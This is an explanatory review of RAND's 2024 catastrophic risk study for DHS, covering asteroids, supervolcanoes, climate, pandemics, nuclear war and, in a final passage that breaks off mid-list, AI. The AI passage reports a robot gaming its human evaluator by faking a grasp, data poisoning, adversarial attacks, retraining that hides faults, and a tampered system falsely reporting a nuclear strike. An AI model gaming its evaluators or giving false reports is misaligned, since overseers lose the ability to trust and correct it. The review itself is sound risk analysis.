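# The 2024 RAND Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security

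## What Congress asked for and how the study was done

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, is a study of six hazards that could set back or end human civilisation: artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and rapid and severe climate change. Its nineteen authors worked for the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), a federally funded research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, runs for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The department's Science and Technology Directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) requested the study to help them carry out the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the Act). RAND released the study in late October 2024 and introduced it to the public in a newsletter dated 31 October,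 *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

### The Act

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. In its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs argued that global catastrophes are unlikely and hard to foresee, but that their consequences are grave enough that the government should prepare for them. The committee's version required the President to assess the risks, with help from a new interagency committee, and to send Congress an unclassified report. The final text, which became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation, has neither requirement. It assigns the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the Administrator of FEMA.

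The Act's definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The Act sets a lower threshold for the threats behind these risks, since the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" is enough to qualify. Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies", which it does not define.

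Many philosophers define existential risk more broadly than the Act does. Willis and colleagues contrast the Act's definition with that of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work prompted much of the academic research on the subject. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. A misguided world government that nobody could ever remove would meet his definition even if everyone survived. It would not be an existential risk under the Act, though it might still be a global catastrophe. Some researchers define extinction as a population of zero, while others set a threshold such as 5,000 survivors.

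The Act doesn't say how many deaths make a global catastrophe. A paper submitted to the United Nations disaster risk office proposed a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. Willis and colleagues use that threshold alongside other measures, because on its own it would include cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million people a year but isn't what people mean by a global catastrophe, and might exclude a slow breakdown of governments. They put more weight on civilisation collapse, which they define as a fairly rapid social and political disintegration, usually with mass death, economic decline and the failure of government. Collapse concerns them both as an outcome and as a route to extinction, since survivors might be unable to deflect an asteroid or might be left with nuclear materials and pathogens.

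The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security to send four congressional committees a detailed assessment by 23 December 2023 and another every ten years after that. Each report must contain expert estimates of cumulative risk over the next 30 years, analyses of the most worrying individual threats, a comprehensive list of possible threats, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years. The Secretary must also consult regularly with experts on each kind of hazard and coordinate the assessment with senior designees from across the government, including the National Security Adviser's office and NASA. Other sections of the Act cover response plans and an exercise to test them.

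### What standing the study has

RAND has none of these duties. A 2002 law lets the Secretary set up research centres such as HSOAC to obtain independent analysis, and the Secretary can adopt, amend or ignore that analysis. Willis and colleagues state that their results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024) has the same disclaimer.

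The study is better understood as an input to the Secretary's report, which was due ten months before the study came out. Some readers have missed the distinction between the two. In *Global Existential Risks*, a commentary written about two weeks after the release, Pielke wrote that DHS had "published" the first assessment under the Act. The commentary mentioned HSOAC's part only in a note.

### How the study worked

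The study is a review of existing literature. Willis and colleagues ran structured keyword searches in databases that included Web of Science, Scopus, Academic Search Complete and an index of preprints, then synthesised the results. Each hazard had one to three authors, with one for asteroids, two for AI and three for supervolcanoes. They used only unclassified, nonsensitive material. This restriction probably excluded little about volcanoes, but it may have excluded more about nuclear war and engineered pathogens, because governments keep some of what they know about those hazards secret.

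Each hazard chapter covers the same topics. The authors first describe the natural and human processes that create the risk and the ways it could unfold, which they call pathways. They then discuss the consequences, the uncertainties, the timing, how the risk is likely to change over the next decade, and what people have done or could do about it. They also judge the quality of the evidence, meaning how well data and models support their conclusions.

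They sort consequences into four categories:

- Mortality is the rough number of deaths within a few years, on a scale with four steps: millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more.
- Ecosystem instability is disruption to the natural systems that make the Earth habitable, up to the destruction of an ecosystem.
- Societal instability is disruption to economies and governments.
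- Reduced human capability is a loss of well-being in such matters as bodily health, ties with other people and control over one's surroundings. The idea comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

For the last three, the authors consider intensity, geographic extent (from regional to global) and duration (from months to centuries). They admit that human capability is the hardest of the four to define, and they don't try to measure it precisely. They look beyond deaths because an event could kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt. Research on risk perception also suggests looking beyond deaths, since people judge hazards by dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control as well as by the number killed. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the two peer reviewers the authors thank, helped found that line of research.

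The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment concentrates on direct effects, although it acknowledges that indirect effects deserve attention too. Indirect effects could account for most of the harm from several of these hazards. The assessment does not keep strictly to direct effects, since its summary for nuclear war counts billions of indirect deaths.

#### Confidence

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment also rates how well anyone understands the steps from a hazard to its final outcome. In its model, an event has one of four direct effects (not catastrophic, catastrophic, civilisation collapse, or extinction), after which humanity either recovers or does not. It assigns high confidence to two points, that people can recover from events short of catastrophe and that extinction would be permanent, though the second is true by definition. Recovery from catastrophe gets medium confidence because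 there are some historical examples. Every other step gets low confidence, including the steps that lead to collapse and to extinction.

A low confidence rating means that the current picture is the best available but could easily change. It does not mean that the outcome is improbable, so a low rating for the claim that a hazard would cause collapse does not support the claim that it would not. Taking "low confidence in extinction" as reassurance would be a serious mistake, because the low ratings apply to exactly the outcomes that the Act is about.

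#### Four places to intervene

Because Congress wanted the risks managed as well as described, the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment sorts possible actions into four groups, which this report will call the mitigation dimensions: reduce the likelihood of the event, disrupt the mechanism that turns it into harm, reduce the severity of the effects, and improve response and recovery. The assessment adapts this scheme from the risk analyst M. Granger Morgan's work on technological dangers, and illustrates it with a severe solar storm that damages electricity grids, a hazard outside the six it covers.

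People can't stop a solar storm, but they could make a disaster less likely by relying less on electricity, though the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment notes that the cost could make other strategies preferable. Grid operators could disrupt the way a storm causes damage by hardening their equipment or installing controls that cut the power automatically when a warning arrives. Utilities could make the disaster less severe by keeping spare high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, or by building small local grids that can run alone. Stocks of food and a well-funded repair operation would help people cope until the power returned. The assessment considers how a hazard does its damage because planners can't choose among these measures if they know only the size and frequency of storms.

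### Why probabilities are not at the centre

Willis and colleagues chose not to build the study around the common calculation of risk as probability multiplied by consequence, and only some of their six assessments contain probability estimates. They describe many decisions in this field as made under deep uncertainty, where any probability is imprecise at best and the effects of possible actions are poorly understood.

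Chapter 3 of the study nearly reverses the standard meanings of two terms for uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty usually means chance that further data cannot remove, such as the next throw of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty usually means ignorance that further data can reduce, such as doubt about whether the die is fair. The chapter instead uses "aleatory" for matters that are known or knowable, such as the probability of a large impact from space, which analysts can estimate from observation and orbital modelling. It uses "epistemic" for matters that are unknown and unknowable, such as the true probability of nuclear war. In the standard sense, doubt about a particular asteroid's path is epistemic, because it shrinks as astronomers track the object. The reversal is not quite complete, since the chapter also uses "aleatory" for the variation in outcomes that good evidence lets analysts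 describe, which is close to the usual sense. But a reader who assumes the standard meanings would conclude that more research could settle the probability of nuclear war, which is the opposite of what the authors believe.

They give two reasons for keeping probabilities away from the centre, sparse evidence and the differences between the hazards.

#### Sparse evidence

AI risk is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. The authors doubt that structured elicitation, in which researchers systematically question experts to estimate probabilities, would help much with risks this new or poorly understood. They expect to have low confidence in any probability estimate for these risks, whatever its source, for the foreseeable future.

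This is a good reason to distrust precise figures. The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment found, for example, that published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. But the argument doesn't apply equally to every risk. The assessment cites supervolcanoes as an example of thin evidence, yet it gives the annual probability of a supereruption to two significant figures. Low confidence in an estimate is also a reason to publish it with a wide range and a warning, and the assessment already has a scale for such warnings.

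Congress also asked for "expert estimates", which suggests that it expected the study to use judgement where records were lacking. Gathering such estimates was possible. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Karger and colleagues, had done so, and Willis and colleagues cite it for the threshold of 5,000 survivors.

#### Hazards too unlike one another

The six hazards come from very different processes. Supereruptions and asteroid and comet impacts are rare natural events that have devastated life on Earth before. People have lived with pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons for decades or longer, but the character of each is changing. AI is a new human activity that has not yet caused a catastrophe. The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment argues that comparing the hazards mainly by probability would hide more than it showed.

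A rare natural event with a stable frequency and a human decision that could change next week may have the same probability this year but call for quite different policies, so one number alone is not enough to compare them. Multiplying probability by harm also raises an ethical difficulty. For extinction, an analyst has to decide how much the lives of people not yet born should count, and one estimate cited in the report puts their possible number at 80 trillion. A utilitarian may let that figure dominate everything else, while someone who puts justice to people now alive first will not. Willis and colleagues wanted a framework that both could accept, and they would have had to take a side to calculate a single figure for expected harm.

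The assessment could still have reported a probability alongside the other information. It puts deaths from all six hazards on one scale by order of magnitude, even though the hazards would kill in different ways. It could have put likelihood on a similar scale, with an "unknown" category where necessary.

#### Storylines

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment uses storylines instead of probabilities. A storyline, a term used by climate researchers and others, is an account of how a hazard would unfold from cause to consequence. In the supervolcano storyline, pressure rises in a shallow magma chamber until the rock above gives way. The eruption carries sulphur gas into the stratosphere, the planet cools, and the cooling harms ecosystems and the societies that depend on them. Setting out these steps makes it easier to see where the uncertainty lies. Geologists understand the eruption and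 its regional effects fairly well, but they know much less about when it will happen and what it would do globally.

Somebody might also intervene at each link in the chain. Planners can test a proposed measure against the story and revise it where it fails. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* adds that people respond more readily to events than to probabilities. It asks the same questions about all six hazards to treat them as comparable case studies, a method taken from the social sciences.

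However, a storyline doesn't show how likely it is. Two storylines may end with the same number of deaths, but if one is a thousand times likelier than the other, a government with a limited budget needs to know. Storylines help in finding ways to address a hazard but are much less useful for deciding which hazard should get the money. The numbers the Act requires bear most directly on that decision.

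### The study against the statute

The U.S. Code requires expert estimates of cumulative risk over 30 years, without qualification. It also requires separate estimates of the likelihood and consequences of individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", a phrase that appears nowhere else in the list of required contents. Willis and colleagues mention the 30-year period in their preface, but their list of tasks does not include a cumulative estimate. The table compares that list with the Act's requirements.

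| Required in the Secretary's report | Treatment in the study's list of tasks |
|---|---|
| Expert estimates of cumulative risk over 30 years, with likelihood and consequences separate | Omitted |
| Analyses of the most concerning threats, with estimates where feasible and credible | Kept, for the six hazards |
| A comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely | Narrowed to scenarios within the six hazards |
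| Technical assessments and lay explanations, including the key factors behind each risk | Kept as a description of factors; no separate mention of lay explanations |
| Limits on assessment, and how research, resources, programmes or new legal authority could overcome them | Narrowed to research |
| A ten-year forecast of the risk, qualitative and quantitative | Kept |
| Proposals for better federal assessment in future | Kept, and extended to managing the risks |
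| Recommendations for legislation, as appropriate | Omitted |
| Other matters that the Secretary thinks appropriate | No counterpart |

Willis and colleagues narrowed the threat list to six hazards based on a debatable reading of the Act. They write that it "narrowly identified" these hazards, but the Act lists them as examples, and the last example covers emerging technologies in general, which they reduced to AI and synthetic biology. They acknowledge that other global risks could appear at any time and call for continued scanning, but their tasks did not include producing the comprehensive list that Congress ordered.

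The missing cumulative estimate is the larger gap, and it would have been hard to fill well. If the hazards were independent, with 30-year probabilities $p_1$ to $p_6$, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_6).$$

The hazards are not independent. The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment lists interactions among them as one of four factors that drive the overall risk, so a sound estimate of the total would have to account for how each hazard changes the others. The total would also mostly reflect disagreement about the most uncertain hazards, nuclear war and AI. At the study's annual rate, a supereruption has about a 0.2% chance of happening in 30 years. The estimates for nuclear war, spread evenly over the century, give anything from almost nothing to about 38% for the same period, although not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. The probabilities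 for AI are disputed at least as much.

Instead of estimating total risk, the study's summary says that overall risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. One could fairly argue that a total would have told Congress little, but the Act separately requires the Secretary to explain what limits the assessment of risk "both cumulatively and for particular threats". The natural reading is that Congress wanted both the estimate and the explanation. A wide range, with an account of which hazards made it wide, would have met that demand better than giving no total.

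The Secretary was still bound by the statute, whichever tasks HSOAC chose. DHS could have met the remaining requirements by providing the cumulative estimate, the full list of threats and the proposals for legislation in its own report. No such report appears to be public, but Congress may have received one that was never released, since the final Act dropped the committee's requirement of an unclassified version.

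## Asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war

Willis and colleagues report a likelihood of some kind for each of the five hazards other than AI, but the estimates are based on very different evidence. Those for asteroid impacts have the firmest basis, because astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date craters. Supereruptions have also left a physical record, but it is patchy. Climate projections combine measurements with models, and pandemic estimates combine history with biology. The estimate for nuclear war depends almost entirely on expert judgement. This order applies only to likelihood, since physicists know far better what a nuclear bomb would do to a city than volcanologists know what a supereruption would do to the world's harvests.

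### Asteroids and comets

A small asteroid causes damage through a blast wave and a pulse of heat. An object more than about 1 km across would also throw hot debris around the planet, start firestorms and fill the atmosphere with soot, which could disrupt the climate for years. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 km across. Willis and colleagues expect that another that size would cause human extinction unless people prepared well in advance.

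Objects about 30 m across, large enough to devastate a city, strike roughly every 100 years. Objects of 300 m, which could devastate a country, strike about every 100,000 years on average, and objects of 3,000 m, which would cause global devastation, strike about every 10 million years. The main source is *Defending Planet Earth*, a US National Academies committee report that gives an uncertainty of about a factor of two in its impact rates.

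The long-run average probably overstates the present danger from the largest asteroids. Astronomers have found most of those more than 1 km across that could hit Earth, and none of these poses a risk for at least a century. The remaining risk comes from asteroids they may have missed and from comets. Comet impacts are less than 1% as likely as asteroid impacts, but there might be only months or a few years of warning.

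Many smaller asteroids are still undiscovered. Nobody saw the 18 m object that exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 until it arrived, and its blast injured more than 1,000 people. In simulations, a 60–80 m asteroid hitting near a medium-sized American city kills tens of thousands of people, and one of about 700 m hitting northwest Africa causes millions of immediate casualties.

Astronomers can quickly settle whether a specific asteroid is a threat, as they did with 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile first observed it on 27 December 2024, two months after the study's release. By late January 2025, its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*. The probability peaked at 3.1% in February, according to Discover Magazine's *Chances of City-Killer Asteroid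 Impacting the Moon Raised*, and NASA then lowered its estimate to 0.004%. The chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon rose to 4.3% before NASA (2026) used observations from the James Webb Space Telescope to rule that out too.

The asteroid's path stayed the same, but each observation narrowed the range of places where it might be in 2032. As the range shrank, Earth took up a growing share of it, so the estimated probability of impact rose. The probability then fell sharply when new data put Earth outside the range. Forecasters of the other four hazards have no comparable observations with which to narrow their estimates.

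### Supervolcanoes

A supereruption leaves at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of volcanic deposits, so even the smallest is about 100 times the size of Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption. Flows of hot gas and rock would kill nearly everyone within about 100 km. The global harm would come from sulphur-driven cooling, which could reach 1–2°C and last up to three years. Willis and colleagues expect hundreds of millions to billions of deaths, mostly from loss of food. They have low confidence in that range because most of the available numbers are speculation or rules of thumb based on crop damage.

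They put the chance of at least one such eruption in any year (the annual exceedance probability) at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to an average interval (return period) of about 15,000 years. Geologists know of only 47 supereruptions, most of them from the past 50 million years. A simple count gives about one every million years, so the reported rate is roughly 70 times higher.

The difference comes from corrections for deposits that have eroded, lie buried or remain undiscovered. As researchers improved these corrections, their estimates of the interval fell from 45,000 to 714,000 years in an early study to 17,000 years (95% confidence interval: 5,200 to 48,000 years) in a recent one.

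Ice cores provide a separate check. Jiamei Lin and colleagues looked for layers of volcanic sulphur that appear in both Greenland and Antarctica. They found three large enough eruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago, and calculated an interval of 14,300 years. The agreement with the estimate from rock is encouraging, but three events are a small sample, and geologists have found only one of them, Taupō in New Zealand, in the rock record.

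Willis and colleagues call 15,000 years the "best estimate" of the interval in one place and a lower bound in another. If it is a lower bound, the highest plausible annual probability is 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the confidence interval for the rock record allows a probability almost three times as high.

An eruption's size is a poor guide to how much it cools the Earth, so even a precise eruption rate would not give the rate of global catastrophes. The 2022 Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai eruption was nearly as large as Pinatubo's on the standard scale, but it released only about 2% as much sulphur. It may have cooled the Earth by 0.004°C, compared with about 0.5°C for Pinatubo. Latitude also matters, since sulphur from a volcano far from the equator may stay in one hemisphere. Humanity has survived at least two supereruptions, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago and at Taupō about 26,000 years ago.

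### Climate change

Greenhouse gases cause climate change by trapping heat. The warming raises sea levels, shifts rainfall and strains farms, water supplies and ecosystems. Most of the resulting disasters would be local or regional. According to Willis and colleagues, a global catastrophe would require many of them to accumulate or trigger one another, as when failed harvests lead to migration and conflict.

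The temperature probabilities come from *The Closing Window*, a United Nations Environment Programme report, and assume current policies and countries' commitments under the Paris Agreement. Warming this century has a 93% chance of exceeding 2°C and a 73% chance of falling between 2°C and 3°C. The chance of more than 4°C is 1% in the study's detailed table and less than 1% in its overview. Greater warming would be more likely if coal use resurged or if the climate were more sensitive than scientists expect. Their best estimate is 3°C of warming for each doubling of greenhouse gases, but the plausible range extends above 5°C.

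Willis and colleagues give 2–3°C as the expected warming by 2100, but elsewhere they give the same range for the middle of the century. The later date fits their other figures better. Reaching 2–3°C by mid-century would be much more worrying, because some scientists warn that it could commit the world to catastrophe later.

Measurements and models support the temperature figures well, but they are much less useful for predicting tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the Earth system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Published estimates of the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will begin an irreversible collapse within 200 years range from 5% to 100%. Estimates for a collapse of the Amazon rainforest by 2100 under moderate warming range from 5% to 95%. The chance that several of the world's main grain regions will fail together is between 0.25% and 50% a year in today's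 climate, depending on the crops and regions.

Willis and colleagues conclude that these probabilities are relatively high, and write that the low end exceeds 1% in almost every case. But four of the seven rows in their table include a low end below 1%. Ranges this wide mainly reflect how little is known about the thresholds, and that uncertainty is not reassuring.

The assessment is more reassuring about mass deaths from climate change. It uses a threshold for catastrophe from *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, which is the death of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people. It found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill that many people in one event, and no evidence that it could do so indirectly, such as through a collapse of global food supplies. Even the total deaths over a century would fall short of the threshold. One projection gives 529,000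 climate-related deaths a year by 2050.

That conclusion depends heavily on the threshold. At 529,000 a year, deaths would take 19 years to pass 10 million, the lower threshold that the study uses elsewhere. Economic losses could pass the matching figure of $10 trillion sooner. Most projections put the damage in 2100 at 1–2% of world output, or $4 trillion to $8 trillion a year, and some recent studies put it at 10–20%. It is debatable whether a threshold for disasters should cover losses spread over decades.

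### Pandemics

A pandemic requires a pathogen that each infected person passes to more than one other person on average. Respiratory viruses with single-stranded RNA genomes are the most likely candidates because they spread easily and evolve quickly. The disease itself causes most of the deaths, but overwhelmed hospitals and economic collapse could cause more.

Natural pandemics can be catastrophic. The Black Death killed 30–50% of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza killed 50 million to 100 million people worldwide. COVID-19 had caused about 7 million recorded deaths by September 2023. There are biological reasons to expect more outbreaks as people and livestock come into closer contact with wildlife. The rate at which new infectious diseases emerged more than quadrupled between 1940 and 2004.

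Willis and colleagues therefore suggest that a pandemic like COVID-19 could happen every 25 to 50 years, instead of every 100. The evidence for an increase is strong, but the numbers are rough. They used the gap between the 1918 flu and COVID-19 as the 100-year baseline, then divided it by two to four.

The assessment also cites annual probabilities for influenza pandemics from work by Madhav and colleagues. A pandemic that kills nearly 6 million people or more has a 1% chance each year. One that matches the 1918 death rate has an annual chance below 0.02%, or less than once in 5,000 years. That seems surprisingly low, given that the 1918 pandemic happened only about a century ago.

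There is much less data on laboratory accidents. Researchers have catalogued 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which people were exposed to highly infectious pathogens, some of them deliberately. An influenza pandemic that killed about 700,000 people in 1977 may have begun with a laboratory accident or a botched vaccine trial, and US intelligence agencies still disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 when the study came out. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the worldwide chance of a pandemic from a research accident at 0.016% to 0.8% a year, a 50-fold range.

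Estimates diverge even more for engineered pathogens. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 10,000 from a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation for biological warfare gives an extinction risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or about 1 in 20,000 over a century. Ord counts more kinds of attack and outcome, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 600 times. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that historical data don't capture the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build.

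Willis and colleagues think a deliberate pandemic is unlikely to pose a greater risk than a natural one in the next decade, though this could change by 2100. An attacker would need a virus that stayed deadly and contagious as it spread and mutated, and scientists can't yet reliably predict those traits from a genome. In one experiment, researchers altered an H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed between ferrets through the air, but the altered virus killed none of them. This is evidence that the task is difficult today, but Willis and colleagues expect scientists to overcome most such obstacles within about 30 years.

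The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment presents its worst cases as illustrations, not forecasts. If a quarter of humanity caught a disease that killed 10% of those infected, 200 million people would die. At the rate of early losses from the sixth-century plague of Justinian, 2 billion to 2.5 billion people would die in a population of 10 billion, although the assessment cautions that public health is far better now.

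### Nuclear war

Blast, heat and radiation from a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within weeks. Burning cities could also send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and damage harvests around the world. This theory, called nuclear winter, accounts for much of the concern that a war could kill billions, including people in countries that took no part.

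Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put in the stratosphere. In a scenario where 50 bombs of 15 kilotons each hit every city of at least 10 million people, worst-case assumptions give up to 165 million tonnes, and more conservative assumptions give less than 10 million. The impact that killed the dinosaurs produced 750 million to 2,500 million tonnes, which is one reason Willis and colleagues consider human extinction unlikely.

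The chapter makes an exception for weapons built and used with the aim of killing everyone. The summary omits this condition and lists human extinction as a possible result of the ecological damage, so someone who reads only the summary will get a more alarming picture than the chapter supports.

#### The forecasts

No large nuclear war has happened, so estimates of its likelihood depend on judgement. The mathematician Martin Hellman used probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that breaks the path to a failure into steps, to estimate the likelihood at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Karger and colleagues, describes a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from nuclear experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The study's table also includes Ord's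 estimate, a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and a figure extrapolated from Aird's database of nuclear risk estimates.

| Estimator | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Large-scale nuclear war | Each year | About 1% |
| Hellman | Large-scale nuclear war | By 2100 | About 54% |
| Institute's experts | Nuclear catastrophe | By 2030 | 1% |
| Institute's experts | Nuclear catastrophe | By 2050 | 3.4% |
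| Institute's experts | Nuclear catastrophe | By 2100 | 8% |
| Institute's superforecasters | Nuclear catastrophe | By 2030 | 0.5% |
| Institute's superforecasters | Nuclear catastrophe | By 2050 | 0.83% |
| Institute's superforecasters | Nuclear catastrophe | By 2100 | 4% |
| Institute's experts | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.55% |
| Institute's superforecasters | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.074% |
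| Aird's database | Nuclear contribution to total existential risk | By 2100 | 1.58% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | Human extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 0.01% |

The estimates cover outcomes too different to compare directly. Hellman estimates the chance of a large nuclear war, whatever the death toll. The institute's forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Hellman's 54% and the experts' 8% could both be right if about one large nuclear war in seven killed that many people. Ord's estimate covers permanent collapse as well as extinction.

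The entry for Ord also appears to be wrong. *The Precipice* gives about 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) for nuclear war, ten times the figure in the table.

The study's summary and the overview of its nuclear chapter both put the top of the range for nuclear war this century at "greater than 80%", but neither gives a source. The figure is higher than every number in the table. It may come from the top of Hellman's range, since 3% a year compounds to about 90% by 2100, but Willis and colleagues do not make that calculation. Without a source, readers can take the figure only as someone's very pessimistic view.

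#### After New START

Willis and colleagues expected the risk of nuclear war to rise over the next decade. Their reasons included China's growing arsenal and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. They feared nothing would replace it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads (RAND, *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe*, 2026). Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally, but the United States let the treaty lapse without responding. Both countries seemed ready to deploy more weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

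Diplomacy has since resumed in a limited form. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to speak of renewed arms control talks, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the summit's result useful but "woefully insufficient", noting that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. These events support the study's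 view of the trend, though nobody knows how much they have changed the annual probability.

### The chances over 30 years

The Act asks about the next 30 years, so annual rates need converting. If an event has probability $p$ each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is $1-p$, and the chance of at least one event in 30 years is

$$1-(1-p)^{30}.$$

For $p = 0.01$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or about 26%.

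| Event | Annual probability | Chance in 30 years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of about 30 m | 1% | 26% | Astronomy and past impacts |
| Influenza pandemic with nearly 6 million deaths or more | 1% | 26% | Estimates by Madhav and colleagues |
| Large-scale nuclear war | 1% | 26% | Hellman's judgement |
| Supereruption | 0.0067% | 0.2% | Incomplete rock and ice records |
| Asteroid of about 300 m | 0.001% | 0.03% | Astronomy and past impacts |
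| Asteroid of about 3,000 m | 0.00001% | 0.0003% | Astronomy and past impacts |

The three events at 26% pose different risks. A 30 m asteroid would devastate an area the size of a city, but it would probably kill few people or none, because most of the Earth's surface is ocean and much of the land is thinly populated. The influenza pandemic's death toll would be about the same as the recorded toll of COVID-19. A large nuclear war could kill a hundred times as many people.

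The formula also assumes that the probability stays the same every year, which is reasonable for asteroids but not for nuclear war. If the true rate of small asteroid impacts could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the chance of one in 30 years is between 14% and 45%. Hellman's range for nuclear war gives 9% to 60%, and many experts would reject his method.

Astronomers can improve the asteroid figure by finding more asteroids, without waiting for one to hit. There is no comparable way to test Hellman's figure for nuclear war. Thirty years without one would be weak evidence about whether he was right, because even at a risk of 1% a year, the chance of no war in that time is about 74%.

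## Artificial intelligence, the hazard with the least evidence

Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, and think it depends largely on how people choose to build and use the technology. They found little empirical evidence about how likely such a catastrophe is or what its effects would be, and little rigorous modelling of either.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system: a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers everything from spam filters to chatbots, and the report warns that the risks vary too much between uses to generalise easily. It contrasts existing systems, which it calls narrow, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for systems that match or exceed people across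 a broad range of mental tasks. "Narrow" was already a poor description of the large language models of 2024, which the report itself describes as general-purpose.

### Four sources of risk

Willis and colleagues list four features of AI that contribute to risk. The first is that AI can give malicious people information they need. In one experiment, researchers altered a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity, and it generated about 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. One of the researchers said that the work would be fairly easy to repeat, but that making the molecules would be a further barrier.

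AI systems are also prone to specification and robustness failures. In a specification failure, the objective that developers give a system doesn't fully capture what they want. In 2017, for example, Paul Christiano and colleagues rewarded a robot each time a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball, and it learned to hover its hand between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the ball. In a robustness failure, a system malfunctions on unfamiliar inputs. Some facial-analysis programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Willis and colleagues attribute the gap to training data consisting mostly of lighter-skinned people.

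Adversarial attacks deliberately exploit such weaknesses. Attackers can corrupt a model by tampering with as little as 0.1% of its training data, and researchers have put stickers on a stop sign to prevent a vehicle's vision system from recognising it.

Finally, errors can be hard to detect and correct. Developers often can't tell why a model produced a particular output, users tend to trust automated advice too much, and some research suggests that retraining can hide a fault instead of removing it.

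These weaknesses are well documented. The evidence runs out further along the chain, between a faulty or misused system and a global catastrophe.

How much the weaknesses matter also depends on how capable AI becomes, and Willis and colleagues took no position on that. Some researchers expected more computing power and data to keep bringing large gains, while others expected shortages or diminishing returns. New methods, or systems that improve themselves, might sustain progress in either case. Progress has not slowed so far. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 leading systems could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help plan multi-step operations, though their performance was uneven.

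### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues argue that AI acts mainly by amplifying other risks, "like pouring gas on a fire", because it has no physical effect of its own, unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon. It can amplify them when malicious people use it or when it steers important systems in ways nobody wanted.

Nuclear war is their most developed example. They think the least likely route is a badly designed system that launches a weapon without any human decision. A much likelier one keeps a person in charge:

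1. A military uses an AI system to help a leader interpret signs of an attack.
2. The system wrongly reports that an enemy nuclear strike is under way, either because of a design failure or because an attacker has tampered with it.
3. The leader believes the report and orders nuclear retaliation.
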